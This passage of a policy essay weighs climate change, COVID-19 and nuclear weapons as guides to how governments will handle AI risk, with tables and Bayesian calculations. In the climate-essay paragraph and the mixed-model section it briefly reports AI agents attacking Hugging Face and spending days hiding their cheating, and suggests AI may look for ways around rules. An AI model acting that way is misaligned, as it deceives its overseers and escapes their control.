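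Much of the disagreement is about how bad it would be for the rival to win. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 15% and cuts the chance that the rival gets there first from 50% to 20%. Racing then adds ten percentage points to the first risk and removes thirty from the second, so it is worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be at least a third as bad as losing control. Somebody who thinks mainly about national survival may consider the two almost equally bad. Somebody who thinks about humanity will probably consider the rival's victory far less bad than extinction. Now suppose that the rival responds by racing too, so that its chance of winning falls only to 40%. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be at least as bad as losing control. The figures are made up, but any estimate that ignores the rival's response will make racing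 look better than it is.

The national framing also gives companies that would oppose regulation anyway a patriotic reason to do so. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), treating leadership in AI as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, major AI companies put national security at the centre of their replies. Amazon said that policies favouring dynamism and open markets would serve national security best.

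### When national measures protect everyone

The national framing need not do harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government acting only for itself can still protect other people. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon might require AI developers to limit what their models reveal about dangerous biology. It might also require companies that make custom DNA to check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Since a pandemic would spread across borders, both rules would also protect people abroad.

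A measure can help even when its purpose is to keep a rival out. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The American government might make companies guard their weights so that China cannot steal them, and the same protections would keep out criminals and terrorists. Proposals of this kind are common in national security writing on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one that combines protecting computing power and model weights with technical barriers to misuse.

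The history of biological weapons supports this reply. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, countries gave up their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States worried that its research would help its adversaries build such weapons cheaply. So the agreement that Sears treated as a triumph for humanity began partly with national self-interest. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) also treats the two kinds of security as intertwined, because a nuclear war that destroyed civilization would defeat the basic purpose of national security, survival.

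Aschenbrenner's critics agree that guarding model weights is useful, but say governments can require it through ordinary regulation. They are right, and the same is true of most measures that AI scientists ask for. But a government indifferent to humanity's prospects may still act if it fears the weights will be stolen, and its motive doesn't change how well the safeguards work.

One way to tell the helpful national measures from the harmful ones is to ask what would happen if the rival copied them.

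| National measure | If the rival does the same |
|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Thieves have fewer models to steal, and both countries are safer |
| Screening DNA orders | Terrorists have fewer suppliers, and both countries are safer |
| Cutting off the other country's supply of chips or materials | Each may slow the other down, but both have more reason to work alone and in secret |
| A crash programme to build superintelligence first | Both have less time for testing, and each has more reason to attack the other |

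Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the outcome to depend also on how dangerous governments think AI is, how hostile they are to their rivals, and how large an advantage they expect the winner to gain. A government that is more afraid of AI-assisted terrorism than of China will tend to choose from the top of the table, while one that expects the winner to dominate the world will lean towards the bottom. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such an option, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans.

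The source of the danger probably matters most. Locks and screening work against outsiders, such as spies and terrorists, and a government has good reason to keep them away from its best technology. Loss of control, however, would begin with a system inside one of the country's own companies. Reducing that danger means testing the system for longer or delaying building it, and either would shrink the lead that governments try to protect when they treat AI as a matter of national security. Tighter secrecy could even increase the danger by keeping outside inspectors away from the laboratories they most need to see.

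If the Super Intelligence Force checks whether American companies can reliably stop their own AI agents, people in every country, including China, will be safer. But if its main job is to keep China from catching up, it could easily conclude that those checks take too long.

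## Which comparison predicts better

The Super Intelligence Force may prepare for a sudden emergency if its officials expect AI to resemble a pandemic, or for decades of negotiation if they expect it to resemble climate change. Both comparisons had advocates well before the incidents of 2026.

### The argument from COVID-19

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made an early case for the pandemic comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world over years rather than days. Under the definition she used, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A slow takeoff sounds safer because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

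Krakovna pointed out that COVID-19 had offered the same advantages and that most governments had wasted them. Health officials had learned from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, but those lessons applied poorly to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, people who dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" seemed prudent, while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She expected the same with AI, and doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

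Some readers were less pessimistic because most governments had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a technology that took years to become dangerous. Others thought the virus's sudden appearance made it a better model for a fast takeoff. Krakovna replied that governments' response in 2020 is a guide to an AI danger that develops over months, while their poor preparation before 2020 is a guide to one that develops over years. Her distinction matters for any test of the comparison because AI has not yet caused an emergency like the one governments faced in March 2020.

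David Manheim objects to comparing AI with biological threats in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are increasingly well understood, whereas AI could do damage through computer systems, courts, markets or governments. Countries have reporting rules for dangerous diseases and safety standards for laboratories, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim found nothing comparable for AI, where it was unclear even which incidents companies should report. California has since begun requiring the largest developers to report serious incidents, but AI still has far fewer such rules.

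A reader replied that it makes no sense to call two things similar or different in general. Two men may have nearly identical hearts and completely different taste in films, so whether one is a good guide to the other depends on the question. Manheim partly agreed. He doesn't mind people citing COVID-19 to show that a fast-growing problem calls for early action, but he opposes the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. The reader's point seems right, so it is more useful to ask which comparison better predicts a particular outcome, such as how soon governments will act.

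### The argument from climate change

Several writers recommend climate policy as a guide for governing AI, including Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025) in *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, from Resources, describes AI as "climate change on steroids" because both could do global and irreversible harm, but AI's worst harms could come within years. It borrows an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who held that even a small chance of catastrophic warming justifies strong policies to prevent it.

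Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* suggested that AI safety might need a patchwork of policies, because climate policy had advanced through a mix of subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants rather than a price on carbon. This near-forecast has held up well. By late 2026, the rules on AI included a Californian law, a partly postponed European law and several voluntary promises. The essay's advice to "play a long game" looks worse now that some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027.

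According to the same essay, AI measures could be less durable than climate measures. Solar power became cheaper than coal, so companies now adopt it out of self-interest, and its manufacturers lobby for policies that favour it. Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI in the same way.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, compares the reaction to the Hugging Face breach with reactions to weather disasters. After each disaster, people were shocked, somebody explained why it was less alarming than it looked, and the news moved on. With the breach, the reassuring explanation was that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for a test. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks a crisis brings rapid change only when a disruptive movement and ready ideas accompany it. AI has had a crisis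 of sorts and has plenty of ideas, but it has no disruptive movement like the school strikes for the climate.

A reader who works on climate policy complained that the parallels in a similar essay were mostly true but gave AI specialists little to act on. The writer replied with three proposals: binding capability thresholds that companies must respect before releasing a model, treaties that put countries at a disadvantage if they leave, and campaigns that work through organisations politicians already trust. These are sensible, but the reply somewhat supports the complaint, because the first two come from the ozone treaty, which set measurable limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Climate policy seems more useful for predicting how governments will behave than for deciding what they should do.

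### How analogies mislead

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to send large forces to Vietnam in 1965. He found that they used earlier wars to reason about the decision, as well as to justify it in public. In his account, an analogy helps policymakers define a situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess that response's chances of success, morality and dangers. Many officials, remembering Korea, thought that the United States could save South Vietnam but would bring China into the war if it went too far. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that the United States would fail, but the president's national security adviser examined that comparison in a memo and rejected it.

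Khong explained such errors with cognitive psychology. People tend to choose a past case that looks similar on the surface and fill gaps in their knowledge of the new case from their memory of the old one. They then hold on to the comparison and discount evidence against it. The island republic's minister might suspect trawlers simply because a neighbouring country once caught one cutting a cable.

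*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) summarises why some analogies come to mind before others. Politicians favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war their country fought. Writers on AI also seem to draw on what they know. Krakovna was writing during the first months of COVID-19, and a climate specialist wrote *Notes from the other existential risk*.

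Leaders also choose analogies to win support for a policy. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Anthony Eden compared Nasser with Hitler in a letter asking President Eisenhower to support military action against Egypt. Eisenhower was unmoved, but the method can work on the public. In the experiments in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, analogies increased Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions.

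The American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 is a cautionary example from public health. That February, a soldier at an army base died of a new swine flu, and officials feared a repeat of 1918, when influenza killed tens of millions. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred people a rare nerve disorder. Russell Alexander, a government adviser, had asked what new facts would make the government change course. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended "Alexander's question" to policymakers as a way to test their assumptions.

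### Predictions and the record

Supporters of each comparison should be able to answer Alexander's question. A fair test needs predictions that differ between the comparisons and that people made before they knew the outcome. The predictions below differ, but they were reconstructed from the history of climate change and COVID-19 by someone who already knew what had happened with AI up to December 2026, so the results deserve less weight than those of a real forecast.

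| Feature | If AI follows climate change | If AI follows COVID-19 | Record, 2023–26 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Measures take decades, tend to last and aim at distant targets | Sweeping measures come within weeks, lapse within a few years and aim to stop harm now | Attention peaked twice in three years, and officials limited access to a few models, but no government imposed a general halt | Neither |
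| Visibility of harm | Worry grows slowly and persists, but people resist costly measures | People change their own habits within weeks, accept limits on daily life and relax as harm recedes | Worry grew quickly, but most Americans have used AI and nobody has asked them to accept a costly limit | Climate, weakly |
| Triggering events | Each event brings a quick reaction that soon passes and repairs the damage more than the cause | One event brings national restrictions within weeks, which last about as long as the danger | Bills followed the Hugging Face disclosure within two days, but no federal law had followed by December | Climate |
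| Attribution | Lawsuits and regulation slowly reach the producers and stay in ordinary politics | Governments blame a rival within weeks, and the quarrel outlasts the emergency | Bills and lawsuits target AI companies, while fear of China discourages limits on them | Both |
| Role of experts | Scientific panels report for decades and leave the choice of measures to governments | An official declares an emergency, and governments adopt experts' measures for as long as it lasts | Two scientific panels report regularly, and nobody can declare an emergency | Climate |

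The climate comparison predicts better in three rows and the COVID-19 comparison in none. But the rows overlap, and much of the climate comparison's lead comes from the absence of sweeping emergency measures on AI by any government. A supporter of the pandemic comparison can answer that no government had locked down its country for a coronavirus in 2019 either. In Krakovna's terms, AI in 2026 may still be in the long period of poor preparation.

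The two comparisons differ over what happens between emergencies. Aid for pandemic preparedness fell soon after each surge, whereas the IPCC has kept working for nearly four decades. Several of the institutes that governments set up to test AI models survived the quiet period after 2024. Their survival seems to fit the climate comparison better, though the quiet period was short.

Some outcomes can't distinguish the comparisons because they are equally likely under each. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favors one comparison over another. It is the probability of the outcome if the first comparison is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the old odds of the first against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

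*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the AI summits with the UN climate conferences. Summits that end without binding rules shouldn't count as evidence for the climate comparison over the pandemic one, because health diplomats also hold such meetings, and their Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. Suppose a summit has a 90% chance of ending without binding rules whether AI is following climate change or pandemics. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so somebody who started with even odds would still have even odds after ten such summits.

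The lack of a federal law more than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure might be stronger evidence. Suppose the climate comparison made this inaction 90% likely. If the breach was AI's equivalent of the COVID-19 outbreak in early 2020, the pandemic comparison might make inaction only 30% likely. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, which would raise the probability that climate change is the better comparison from 50% to 75%. But if the breach was only AI's equivalent of SARS, the pandemic comparison might make inaction 80% likely. The ratio would then be about 1.1, and the probability would rise to just 53%.

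*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to using such calculations in case studies, cautions that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously. The numbers here are invented. Supporters of the pandemic comparison can also decide that the breach was like SARS after seeing that Congress passed nothing. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance what kind of event would count as AI's equivalent of March 2020.

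### A mixed model

Climate change includes sudden disasters, and long quiet periods separate pandemics, so the two comparisons may describe different phases of one process. In a mixed model, AI's capabilities and society's dependence on them grow gradually, with short emergencies interrupting that growth. Legislatures and standards bodies do most of their work in the slow phases, while officials respond to emergencies with quick, narrow measures, often without a new law.

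The record partly supports this. In 2026 American officials had OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to particular models, which was closer to quarantining one ship than to a national lockdown. Resources also mentions reports that the White House might review new models before release, after Anthropic warned of what its Mythos model could do to power grids and banks. Ordinary legislatures passed the European and Californian laws, and neither law was a response to an AI disaster.

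The model's weakness is that it fits almost anything, because a quiet year counts as accumulation and a busy one as an emergency. It is worth testing only if it rules something out. It would look wrong if governments kept emergency controls on AI for many years after the incident that prompted them, or if Congress passed a strict limit on AI development in a year when nothing alarming had happened.

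Combining the two precedents also leaves out the fact that an AI system's dangerous abilities are largely the ones that make it valuable. A government that restrains AI may therefore give up military and economic power. By contrast, no country wants more carbon dioxide for its own sake, and few would want a virus that infects their own citizens. This difference makes a national framing more likely for AI than we would expect from either precedent.

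The most capable AI also has far fewer producers than fossil fuels do. Officials can reach all the American AI producers with a few telephone calls, which helps explain how they could restrict particular models without a law.

AI systems may also act on their own and deliberately look for ways around rules, which an evolving virus can't do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to hide their cheating. A measure that worked against one generation of models might therefore fail against the next, even if nobody repealed it.

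AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) draws on several fields because no other single field has to cope with such rapid change, deliberate adversaries, so many kinds of harm, and damage that falls mainly on outsiders. It recommends learning about speed from finance, adversaries from cybersecurity, the variety of harms from how large firms manage their risks, and harm to outsiders from environmental assessment. Forecasters could also use a different comparison for each of these features.

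### Whether nuclear weapons fit better

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for something dangerous that governments want anyway. McNamara observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that leaders of great powers often treat AI as an arms race in which those who fall behind lose their status. From the nuclear precedent alone, one would expect governments to refuse international control, restrict the key materials and make a few narrow agreements with their rivals. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents that resembles the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. Comparisons with climate change or COVID-19 would not have suggested the chip controls.

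*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The superpowers signed it in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If AI follows that pattern, there will be no binding agreement until the United States and China feel similarly exposed, and AI may advance too quickly for them to wait that long.

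Neither country could count on a comfortable lead in the meantime. Toby Ord, another researcher in the review, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its tight security. He concludes that developers should not leave safety research until just before they achieve powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

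Critics of the nuclear comparison can point to many differences. Governments controlled the bomb from the start, while companies build AI and sell it to the public. The destruction of Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and AI has had no such event. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

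*The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that AI and nuclear technology are too different for AI to have its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping a general-purpose technology from spreading. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, proposes nuclear *winter* rather than nuclear war as the model for the AI threat. It warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

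Most of these objections concern whether nuclear institutions would work for AI. They weaken the comparison less as a forecast, because governments may well try to control AI as they controlled the bomb, even if the attempt fails. A larger problem for the forecast is that nuclear weapons don't choose their own targets, so their history offers little guidance on how politicians will react to machines that appear to have intentions.

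### Too few precedents

Climate change and COVID-19 differ on all five features at once, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered. Even if each feature could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and the two precedents cover only two. AI probably has a different combination from both. COVID-19 isn't even typical of pandemics, since the response to HIV was much slower.

More precedents would help. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* uses four: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Asteroids are a useful addition because they separate features that usually go together. They involve no enemy and have done little visible harm in living memory, yet the United States pays astronomers to find the dangerous ones, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into one and changed its orbit. The United States did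 this without an emergency, through a programme that is cheap by government standards and requires no industry to give anything up. This fits the pattern at the Security Council, where members agreed most easily on measures that required little of the most powerful countries.

A longer list of precedents makes it easier for people to find one that supports what they already believe. Each history also happened only once, so nobody knows how easily it could have gone differently. Some of the nuclear researchers call this the "n=1 problem". AI may also change faster than scholars can work out what it resembles.

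The best way to test these comparisons is to make specific predictions now. Suppose an AI incident in 2027 kills many people in a rich country, or cuts off its power or water for days. If the pandemic comparison is right, that country's government would impose compulsory national limits on AI within about two months. If the climate comparison is right, there would be hearings, compensation and repairs, but no such limits. If no such incident happens, the pandemic comparison suggests that the testing institutes will start to lose money and staff by the end of 2027. The climate comparison suggests that they will keep both but get no power to stop a model's release. If the nuclear comparison is the best guide, the United States and China will do more to restrict each other's AI than their own.
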